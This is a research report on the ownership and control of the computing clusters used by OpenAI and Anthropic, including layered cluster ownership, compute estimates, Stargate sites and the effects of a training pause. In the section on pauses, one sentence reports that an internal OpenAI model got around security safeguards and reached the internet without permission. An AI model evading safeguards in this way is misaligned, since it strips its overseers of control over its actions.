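# Who controls the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic train on

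## What it means to control a computing cluster

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, develop some of the most capable AI models in the world. Making and running these models takes enormous amounts of computing capacity, or compute, which comes from specialized chips. Data-center companies install tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips at one site and network them into a cluster, so that they can work on a single job.

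Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic owns much of the hardware it uses. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry, both rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic now also rents from SpaceX. Other parties' stakes in the machines matter little day to day while a lab wants every chip it can get, but they matter more when a lab postpones training its next model, as both did in autumn 2026.

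### Training and serving

To train a model, chips process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, can occupy a big cluster for weeks or months. Serving, or inference, means running a finished model for customers. It consists of many small jobs, so a lab can spread it over several sites, and the workload rises and falls with demand.

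Labs also use a lot of compute on experiments that never become products. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving models to users and research and development, which includes training. In 2024, most of the research and development share went to experiments rather than the final training runs that produced released models. If that held in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute. A lab that postpones its next big run may therefore free up fewer chips than one would guess.

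### The layers of a cluster

"Controlling" a cluster can mean at least six things, and a different company can do each. Suppose an invented lab, Novalab, uses a cluster of 100,000 chips. Fieldgate owns the land and the connection to the power grid. Brickhall leases the land and owns the building. Rackhold owns the chips. Runwell rents the building, keeps the machines powered, cooled and networked, and charges Novalab for the service. Novalab leases the chips from Rackhold for five years, which gives it the right to decide what runs on them. Lendmark lent money to Brickhall and Rackhold and holds the building and the chips as collateral. The chip maker, Siliworks, has given Lendmark a backstop, a promise to take over the chip lease or cover part of the debt if Novalab stops paying.

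| Layer | Holder | While Novalab pays | If Novalab stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Fieldgate | Collects ground rent; decides whether the site can grow | Can lease the site to someone else if Brickhall fails too |
| Building | Brickhall | Collects rent from Runwell | Can end the lease if Runwell misses its rent |
| Chips | Rackhold | Collects lease payments | Can take the chips back, then lease or sell them |
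| Daily operation | Runwell | Runs the site; has physical access to every machine | Can shut Novalab out and look for another customer |
| Right of use | Novalab | Chooses which jobs run | Loses the right |
| Debt | Lendmark | Collects interest and repayments | Can claim the chips, and the building if Brickhall defaults |
| Backstop | Siliworks | Has no role | Can take over the chip lease or arrange a sale |

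If Novalab stops training but keeps paying, none of the events in the last column occurs. Novalab still decides how the chips are used, unless a contract gives another company a right to unused ones. It can use them to serve customers or run experiments, or it can leave them idle. Rackhold owns every chip but has little say over their use.

In a bankruptcy, by contrast, Rackhold loses its only income and cannot repay Lendmark. Siliworks, which until then had nothing to do with running the cluster, can take over the lease and so choose the next user. Runwell still owes rent to Brickhall and needs a new customer for the space. Whoever buys the chips may even move them out of the building.

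Runwell owns neither the building nor the chips, but its staff control access to the chips and could disconnect Novalab within minutes. Doing so without grounds in the contract would be a breach, and Novalab could sue, but it would be without the chips in the meantime. So the company able to cut a lab off may not be the one with the right to do so.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind new clusters for Anthropic, and almost every role in the example above has a real counterpart there. Developers bring sites, permits and grid connections. Project companies own the buildings, and a company that exists only for this deal buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. The chip supplier Broadcom can take over that lease if Anthropic defaults. Keeping the lease, the chips and the debt in one small company lets lenders see exactly what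 they can claim. Epoch AI also points out that a site with a large power connection can't be replaced by an empty parcel of land. This gives a company like Fieldgate more leverage than its place at the bottom of the stack suggests, at least before construction starts and when a lease runs out.

### Hyperscalers, neoclouds and tenants

Many clusters involve fewer parties. A hyperscaler is one of the largest US data-center companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Oracle. A hyperscaler that rents out a cluster it built for itself may keep the site, the building, the chips and the daily operation, and give up only the right of use to another company, the tenant. "Owner" alone means the company with title to the chips.

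Epoch AI sorts hyperscalers' use of compute into three broad categories: renting it to customers, supplying their own AI labs, and running AI inside their own products, such as the systems that choose which ads and posts people see. Epoch could not say which of the three is largest. Google is the clearest case of a hyperscaler that competes with its own customers, since it rents chips to Anthropic and also develops the rival Gemini models through Google DeepMind. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), an accounting study of the AI build-out, notes that Meta is sometimes classed as only a "quasi-hyperscaler" because its data centers, though they rival the others' in global reach, mainly support its own applications.

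A neocloud is a smaller, newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest, with 850 megawatts of active data-center capacity by Epoch AI's count in early 2026. Others include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Because a neocloud's main business is renting, it has less use for spare chips itself than Google would.

These words describe roles, and one company can have several. Meta owns computing capacity and rents more from Google and CoreWeave. Microsoft rents from neoclouds and passes some of that capacity on to its own customers. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, trains models on its own chips and also rents chips to Anthropic and Google. Tenants can also become owners. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's stock-market filing includes plans to set up its own data centers.

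A small tenant can pay by the chip-hour and leave at any time. Large tenants usually sign for dedicated capacity and commit to a minimum payment, which they owe whether or not they use the chips. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts of this general kind, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

### Who owns AI compute and who uses it

Chips differ a lot in computing power, so Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion compares the chips' rated peak speeds, and the ratio can be higher or lower on real jobs.

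On this measure, Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A shorter Epoch AI post gave about two-thirds, up from around 60%, so the increase is more certain than the exact share. Google held around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). "Owned" is used loosely in these figures because Epoch AI assigns chips to companies informally, and outside investors may hold part of the title through companies like the invented Rackhold.

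Counting compute by use gives a different result. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five leading developers were using for research, training and serving in December 2025. Epoch AI thinks each range is 90% likely to contain the true figure. SpaceXAI is the former xAI.

| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
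| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The evidence behind these rows varies in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that into chips using the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending gave a similar figure, 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute that year. Cheaper chips or a late surge in capacity could explain the gap, but Anthropic's figure is less reliable. The ranges for Google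 DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders must guess how the parent companies divide their chips.

Ownership and use need separate totals. A chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft counts as owned by Microsoft and used by OpenAI, so adding the totals would count it twice. Neither total is a reliable estimate of the other. Google DeepMind used perhaps a third of the compute Google owned, while OpenAI used more than 1.7 million H100-equivalents and owned almost none of them.

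Control of some capacity is still hard to determine. Amazon, Google and Microsoft serve the labs' models to their own cloud customers, and a lab may be unable to switch the chips used for this to research, even when it pays for them. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding this capacity could change the labs' totals by 10 to 25%.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI accounted for about 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all five developers together probably accounted for less than half. A pause by one lab would therefore free a modest part of the world's supply, but that capacity would be much larger relative to a single competitor's. Half of OpenAI's compute, roughly its research and development share, would be about 870,000 H100-equivalents, more than all the compute SpaceXAI was using.

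These totals are now a year old. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world capacity has risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against a reported $6.8 billion on cloud compute in the whole of 2025. OpenAI's spending has been growing threefold a year. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, said in an August interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for these two labs. Their share of the total is probably higher now than the 2025 estimates show.

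### What a pause could be

A pause here means a halt to training new frontier models, the most capable of their time. The simplest case is a single lab choosing to stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026 that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him giving the main reasons as improving the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. When one lab stops alone, its competitors keep training and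 remain short of chips.

Several labs could also stop together. On September 12, 2026, the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Under a proposal that Fudan University summarizes, frontier labs in several countries would suspend development at the same time rather than only slow it, provided others could verify the halt. The reasoning is that a lab stopping alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. A joint halt would also remove the labs most likely to take any spare training capacity, though they might still want more chips to serve their models.

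A law could impose the halt on everyone within its reach, including the AI teams inside Google, Meta and SpaceX. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, uses "pacing the frontier" to mean moderating when AIs above a set capability level are developed within a jurisdiction, which may be the US alone or many countries under an agreement (AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). A law covering only the US would leave foreign developers free to train on whatever computing capacity they could rent. Legislation might also stop short of a halt. Amodei's proposals include a speed limit to keep AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

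In the last case, the lab goes further than a pause and stops operating. It stops serving models as well as training them, and eventually it stops making payments, at which point the lenders and backstops become involved. Its customers would presumably move to its competitors, who would then need more chips to serve them.

In all four cases there may be freed capacity, meaning compute that a lab no longer needs for training. The lab might keep it for serving models or research. The owner might give it to its own AI team or rent it to other tenants, or the chips might sit idle. Which of these happens determines whether a pause reduces total frontier training or only moves it to another company.

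## Who owns the clusters OpenAI uses

By late 2026, OpenAI had arranged to get computing capacity from at least nine suppliers. Epoch AI counts Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as the main ones. Several of the others have promised much more capacity than they have built so far. Nobody has said publicly who will own the chips at the largest planned site.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*), so outsiders can't look up its contracts in a prospectus. They rely on announcements, suppliers' filings, the press and satellite images. In the table below, "disclosed" means published by a party to the deal, "reported" means published by the press, and "inferred" means estimated or deduced by outsiders.

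Companies usually give a cluster's size in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW) of either IT power, which is what the computing hardware can draw, or facility power, which adds cooling and other overheads. The cluster in Abilene, Texas, has about 0.8 GW of IT power and 1.2 GW of facility power. The figures here are IT power unless the text says otherwise. Most are estimates from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and related pages. Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

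| Supplier | Sites and chips | Running for OpenAI | Promised | Chip owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Fairwater Atlanta (Nvidia GB200); other Azure sites | Part of 636 MW at Atlanta (inferred); unknown elsewhere | $250 billion of Azure services (reported) | Microsoft |
| Oracle | Abilene (Nvidia GB200 and probably B300); four sites under construction | 618 MW in September (disclosed); 824 MW in November (inferred) | About 5,000 MW more by the end of 2028 (inferred) | Oracle |
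| CoreWeave | Sites unknown | Unknown | $22.4 billion of capacity (reported) | CoreWeave (inferred) |
| Amazon Web Services | Sites unknown; Nvidia chips | Unknown | $38 billion over seven years (disclosed) | Amazon (inferred) |
| Google Cloud | Sites unknown | Unknown | Terms not public | Google (inferred) |
| Cerebras | Sites unknown; Cerebras's own chips | Unknown | 750 MW through 2028 (disclosed) | Not public |
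| TensorWave | Sites unknown; AMD MI455X | Unknown | 457 MW over six years (disclosed) | Not public |
| SB Energy | Milam County, Texas; Pike County, Ohio | None | 857 MW in Texas (inferred); about 8,000 MW in Ohio (disclosed) | SoftBank in Texas (inferred); not public in Ohio |
| G42 | Abu Dhabi | Unconfirmed | 1,000 MW (reported) | Not public |

The dollar sums come from *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure* (Becher, 2025), which listed them in November 2025, and later deals may have raised them. The newest supplier is TensorWave, a cloud company that uses AMD chips. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported its contract in November 2026. CoreWeave had 850 MW active for all its customers in early 2026, so OpenAI could have been using at most that much of its capacity then.

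OpenAI also has deals with chip companies. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* lists 10 GW of Nvidia systems under a letter of intent, 6 GW of AMD chips, and 10 GW of chips that OpenAI is designing with Broadcom. These should not be added to the table, because the chips would have to go into somebody's data center. TensorWave's AMD chips, for example, may count toward the 6 GW. In late 2025 OpenAI was still getting its Nvidia chips through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

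### From one supplier to nine

From 2019 to 2023, Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and only cloud provider. According to Becher, their contract required OpenAI to do all its training and serving on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. One cluster from the Azure years, in Goodyear, Arizona, has 100,000 Nvidia H100s and draws 143 MW, according to Epoch AI data republished in *Power & grid demand*.

OpenAI outgrew this arrangement quickly. Its compute capacity grew from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to the company's own figures, which Epoch AI collected. In February 2025 it had to stagger the release of its GPT-4.5 model because, chief executive Sam Altman said, it had "run out of GPUs".

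Microsoft loosened its control over who supplies OpenAI's compute in two steps. In January 2025 it exchanged exclusivity for a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to give Microsoft the first chance to supply any new capacity but could go to another company if Microsoft declined. OpenAI began using Google's cloud that June. In October 2025, OpenAI restructured and renegotiated the contract. Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal, and OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services. By mid-November, OpenAI had also signed with Amazon.

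The biggest Microsoft site that outsiders can link to OpenAI is near Atlanta. It is part of Fairwater, a group of sites that Microsoft is connecting with dedicated high-speed lines to train a model together. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026), the developer QTS built the campus and leases it to Microsoft, which owns the chips. Epoch estimates that the site had 636 MW running by June 2026, with computing power equivalent to about 769,000 H100s.

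It is unclear how much of Microsoft's Atlanta site OpenAI uses. SiliconANGLE (2025) named OpenAI as one of the site's biggest customers. *WSJ 11.11.2025 summary Data Center* (Herrera, 2025) added the French lab Mistral and xAI, and reported that Microsoft would train its own models there too. OpenAI may therefore already share the site with Microsoft's AI team and at least two competing labs.

A second Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, has the largest planned capacity of any data center Epoch tracks, at 2,263 MW in 2028. Microsoft has not said how much of it OpenAI will get.

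At the end of 2025, the Atlanta and Abilene sites together had about 643,000 H100-equivalents. Even if OpenAI was using every chip in Atlanta, the two sites supplied only 37% of the 1.74 million that Epoch estimates it was using in total. The rest must have been in older Azure sites, at CoreWeave, and in other places that are hard to identify from outside. The two sites now hold about 1.79 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI's estimated total at the end of 2025.

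### What "Stargate" names

Many of OpenAI's newer sites carry the name Stargate, but no single company owns them all. Stargate began in January 2025 as a $500 billion plan announced at the White House. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US* lists its leaders as OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment company SoftBank, and MGX, an investment firm from the United Arab Emirates.

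The partners set up a Stargate company, but it seems to have played little part in early construction. According to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*, the company had reportedly signed no contracts by July 2025, while Oracle and OpenAI went ahead without SoftBank. The Stargate company had also put no money into Abilene, the flagship site.

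That same month, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) redefined Stargate as the company's "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which includes its partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave as well as foreign investment in US infrastructure. Microsoft also supplies some services "through Stargate". In practice, "Stargate" means computing for OpenAI, and you have to look up who owns each site.

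OpenAI had wanted to own more. The Information reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that OpenAI's staff spent early 2025 scouting for land, and that executives discussed turning Stargate into a separate company that would build data centers and lease them back to OpenAI. The cost of borrowing stopped them, because lenders offered much better terms if a more creditworthy company, such as Oracle, signed the lease. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters*, reports that Altman also told reporters at a press event in Abilene that it is easier to pay for chips over time, because they are a huge part of the cost and OpenAI earns its revenue month by month as customers use them.

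### Abilene, layer by layer

Abilene is the only US Stargate site known to be running. Its ownership chain is the best documented of any OpenAI cluster, mostly because of reporting by the Financial Times and The Information in 2025. *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*, by Siegler, brings that reporting together.

**Land.** Lancium, a company that develops large sites with power connections, owns the land under the campus. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists it among the project's partners. The land is the least documented layer, since the reports on the financing cover every layer above it but don't mention Lancium.

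Crusoe, a data-center developer, built the eight buildings. It co-owns them with Blue Owl, an asset manager, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, an investment fund.

Crusoe and Blue Owl raised $15 billion. About $5 billion was their own cash, and JPMorgan provided most of the debt in two loans totaling $9.6 billion.

Oracle leases the site for 15 years and owns the chips. In May 2025 it was planning to spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 Nvidia GB200s. That figure comes from press reports and may be too high, since Epoch puts the capital cost of the entire finished site at $31.2 billion.

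Oracle runs its cloud service on the machines. Epoch doesn't regard Oracle as the facility's operator, so Crusoe presumably manages the power and cooling.

**Use.** OpenAI rents the computing capacity from Oracle.

Oracle is in a strong position at Abilene because it both owns the chips and rents the building. In the invented example of Novalab, two different companies held those roles. If OpenAI's right to use the cluster ended, Oracle would still have rent to pay, but it would also have the chips and a building to run them in, so it could pick the next user without negotiating with Crusoe for space. JPMorgan's loans financed the site and construction, so the bank's claim is presumably on the buildings and would matter only if the owners defaulted.

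In an earlier version of the deal, Oracle would have leased the servers to Microsoft, which would have provided them to OpenAI. Microsoft chose not to take on the lease.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) tracks the site building by building. Each building holds about 50,000 chips and adds 103 MW. The first was running in September 2025, the second by that December, and the third and fourth around May 2026. On September 10, Oracle told investors it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW, to the customer.

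Epoch's completion date for the last two buildings is an extrapolation. In satellite images from March 2026, Building 8 looked about as far along as Building 3 had the previous September. Building 3 took roughly another seven months, so Epoch assumed the same for Building 8 and counted the site as complete on November 1, with 824 MW and just over a million H100-equivalents. This kind of reasoning has gone wrong at Abilene before. In mid-April Epoch thought four buildings were running. Days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, enough for only two buildings, and Epoch moved the other two back to May. It is safest to treat 618 MW as established and 824 MW as likely.

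OpenAI dropped a plan to expand at this site, and Microsoft has since arranged with Crusoe to take the 900 MW site next door.

### The Stargate sites still under construction

Six more US sites were under development in April, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The capacities in the table are from Epoch's later pages *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*, *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* and *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (all 2026). The chip owners listed are the companies that said in 2025 they would supply the hardware. Ownership could still change at sites that have no chips yet.

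| Site | Developer | Expected chip owner | Planned IT power | Epoch's date for completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 1,750 MW | End of 2028 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 1,400 MW | November 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 988 MW | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 902 MW | End of 2028 |
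| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 857 MW | End of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Under 300 MW (facility power) | Unknown |

None of these sites was running as of Epoch's most recent updates, which date from May to July 2026. Excluding Lordstown, they total about 5,900 MW, seven times as much as Abilene.

Shackelford County is probably the furthest along. Vantage planned to hand over the first building in late 2026, but a state filing lists February 2027 as the end of construction. Epoch allows another six months to install and test the equipment, so the first chips would be working in August 2027. Another company, VoltaGrid, is to supply the electricity. In November it got a permit for 620 gas engines with a combined 2,582 MW, according to Thomas (2026) in the Cleanview newsletter. Its earlier permit would have covered less than half of what the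 campus needs. Generating electricity on site avoids the wait for a grid connection, but it makes the tenant depend on the power company as well as on the landlord and Oracle.

The land in Wisconsin came from another company, Cloverleaf Infrastructure, which prepares sites with power and passes them to developers (OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Oracle announce Stargate data center site in Wisconsin*).

Oracle has to finance the chips for all four of its unfinished sites. In November it said it had secured all the funding for its current round of investment (ServerNews, 2026), so these sites are less likely to stall for lack of cash.

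The data center OpenAI came closest to owning is in Milam County. OpenAI had hoped to build it alone, while SoftBank wanted to develop and own it. After weeks of talks in Japan, they agreed to split the roles, and announced the deal in January 2026. Each invested $500 million in SB Energy, a SoftBank company that builds power plants and data centers. SB Energy builds and runs the campus, and OpenAI controls the design, including the cooling, the racks and how the chips are connected. Tom's Hardware suggests that control of the design was what OpenAI really wanted. I'm less sure it would help OpenAI in a dispute, because designing a cluster gets a lab chips that suit its work but doesn't make the lab their owner.

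OpenAI's main project abroad is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. The details here may be unreliable because they come only from an anonymous wiki, *gigawatt site inventory*. The wiki lists G42, an Emirati company, as the builder and OpenAI and Oracle as the operators. It gives 1 GW as the planned capacity of the first cluster, with 200 MW due in 2026. It is unclear whether that 200 MW is running yet.

### The Ohio campus

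On August 17, 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for about 8 GW of IT power, more than all of the sites above combined. The campus, called PORTS-Pike, is at a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. News reports often call it a 10-gigawatt campus, but that number refers to the power generation planned for the site.

According to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, the land is partly private and partly controlled by the US Department of Energy. The utility AEP Ohio is to build the transmission lines, and SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center. Nvidia is the exclusive supplier of the computing hardware and has promised to cover part of the losses on the land, power and buildings if OpenAI fails to pay.

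Who will own the chips? OpenAI (2026) leaves this out of its announcement, which says only that SB Energy owns "the data center" and that the site will exclusively host Nvidia hardware. There are some clues, though:

- Nvidia's guarantee stops at the land, power and building shell. This suggests that somebody will finance the chips separately.
- Before the deal, Oladimeji (2026), in *OpenAI in Early Talks for 10GW Data Center Lease in Ohio*, reported that OpenAI would control the infrastructure under the lease and deploy Nvidia hardware there.
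- Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also spoke of OpenAI deploying the machines, in a statement that Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, quotes.

I think OpenAI will probably supply the chips at PORTS-Pike itself, but that doesn't mean it will own them. The Wall Street Journal's sources expect hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips at the site, and another company could own them solely to lease them to OpenAI. Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate* cites a 2025 Reuters report that OpenAI might borrow to finance chip leases. SoftBank could also be the owner, as Epoch expects it to be in Milam County. If OpenAI does own the chips, PORTS-Pike would be the first very large cluster where it doesn't get them through a cloud company.

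The first 800 MW should arrive in 2028, and construction is due to continue through 2032. OpenAI says the project depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. In July, Ohio's environmental agency found one of the water-quality filings incomplete and asked for more information. The first gas plant now awaiting approval would provide up to 2 GW of the 9.2 GW of gas power in the full plan. SB Energy is also small for a project of this size. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the largest AI commitments with the yearly revenue of the suppliers that hold them, and reports a ratio of 2,057 for SB Energy and 9.9 for Oracle.

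OpenAI may yet own data centers elsewhere. In November it promised to pay the full electricity and infrastructure costs of future US campuses that it "owns and operates", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). As of early 2026, it owned no data centers, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Which clusters train models

A pause in training would affect some of these suppliers much more than others. OpenAI rarely says which workloads it runs at which sites, and there is good evidence for only a few of them.

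The evidence of training is clearest for Abilene, where OpenAI said in July 2025 that it had begun running early training and serving workloads. The evidence for Atlanta is indirect. Microsoft designed the site for training, and Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that a single data center is no longer enough for the largest models. Epoch concludes that the site "likely" provides training compute for OpenAI. The Amazon contract covers both training and serving, according to Becher. OpenAI says it wants to use the Ohio campus for frontier training as well as for its products.

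Cerebras is the only supplier whose capacity appears to be just for serving. OpenAI bought it to answer users quickly, and Cerebras's unusually large chips avoid the delays of passing data between many small ones. Google's cloud may also be mainly for serving, but I infer that from the timing, since OpenAI turned to it when ChatGPT was expanding. I would not guess whether the capacity from CoreWeave, TensorWave and Abu Dhabi is mainly for training or serving.

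Oracle and Microsoft own the running clusters with the best evidence that OpenAI trains on them. Microsoft could use chips that OpenAI no longer needed to train its own models, while Oracle's business is renting them out. The number of chips involved is hard to estimate even at Abilene, because OpenAI can divide a site between training, experiments and serving, and it hasn't published the split.

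## Who owns the clusters Anthropic uses

By late 2026, Anthropic had four computing deals worth more than $100 billion each. Three are with Amazon, Google and SpaceX. Under the fourth, Anthropic leases chips designed by Google and Broadcom and owned by single-purpose companies. Microsoft and a group of smaller cloud companies supply the rest of Anthropic's computing power.

Anthropic's contracts are easier to trace than OpenAI's because Anthropic published a prospectus on October 26, 2026, ahead of its stock-market listing. The prospectus has much more detail on money than on places, so Anthropic's sites are harder to trace. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that large parts of the contracts are blacked out, including chip prices.

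Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, in a November amendment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, so most of the total pays for capacity in later years.

The labels in this table mean the same as in the OpenAI table. TPUs are Google's AI chips, and Trainium chips are Amazon's.

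| Supplier | Sites and chips | Running for Anthropic | Promised | Chip owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Project Rainier and other sites; Trainium | Unknown | Up to 5,000 MW (disclosed) | Amazon |
| Google Cloud | Sites unknown; TPUs | Unknown | More than 1,000 MW (reported) | Google |
| Leased TPUs, first batch | Fluidstack sites in four states | At least one site (inferred) | More than 1,000 MW (disclosed) | AI XPV Platform |
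| Leased and other TPUs from 2027 | Mostly in the US | None | About 3,500 MW (reported) | A second single-purpose company for part; rest not public |
| SpaceX | Colossus and Colossus II; Nvidia | Part of more than 1,000 MW (inferred) | Up to $120.5 billion of capacity (disclosed) | SpaceX |
| Microsoft Azure | Sites unknown; Nvidia (inferred) | Unknown | $44.9 billion of services (disclosed) | Microsoft (inferred) |
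| Akamai | Sites and chips unknown | Unknown | $11.6 billion over seven years (disclosed) | Akamai (inferred) |
| CoreWeave | Sites unknown; Nvidia (inferred) | Unknown | $6.8 billion (reported) | CoreWeave (inferred) |
| Nscale and Lambda | Sites unknown; Nvidia Vera Rubin | Unknown | Unknown | The cloud companies (inferred) |
| Volta Infra | Norway; Nvidia Vera Rubin | Unknown | 133 MW (reported) | Not public |

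OpenAI's memo to its investors put Anthropic's running capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, assumed an average of 2 GW of IT power in 2026 when it modeled Anthropic's revenue. A rough check supports that assumption. 22V Research puts the price of recent deals at about $16 million per megawatt a year. At that price, the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter would pay for about 2.5 GW. Anthropic paid more than that for some of its capacity, so the true figure is probably a little lower.

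### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Amazon seems to own every layer of the clusters it provides to Anthropic, which has only the right to use them. Amazon designs the Trainium chips and installs them in its own data centers. Its best-known cluster for Anthropic is Project Rainier, whose main campus is near New Carlisle, Indiana. In October 2025 Amazon said nearly half a million Trainium2 chips were running across Rainier's sites, but that count is now a year old. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to 5 GW of capacity, though Amazon may deliver less.

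Google supplies TPUs to Anthropic in two ways. One is through Google Cloud, which rents out chips that Google owns and runs. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites reports of up to a million TPUs and more than 1 GW. A million TPUv7s would have nearly twice the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025.

The other TPUs go into buildings that Google doesn't own, and Anthropic leases the chips from investor-financed companies. Identical TPUs running Claude can therefore have different owners, and of these only Google has its own AI team that could use the chips.

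Google's role is growing. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPUs, starting in 2027. The investment site Inter Capital puts the capacity at about 3.5 GW. Anthropic's separate commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first prospectus and its first amendment (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

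Much less is public about Anthropic's use of Microsoft's clusters. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft through May 2033, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Which Azure sites it uses is unknown, so it is unclear whether Anthropic and OpenAI have chips on the same Microsoft campuses.

### SpaceX

SpaceX, Anthropic's newest large supplier, owns the Nvidia chips and runs the two clusters, Colossus and Colossus II, around Memphis on both sides of the Tennessee-Mississippi border. Askhoma's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*, a repost of a press report, gives their combined size as more than 1 GW. Anthropic shares the clusters with SpaceX, which was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II in May.

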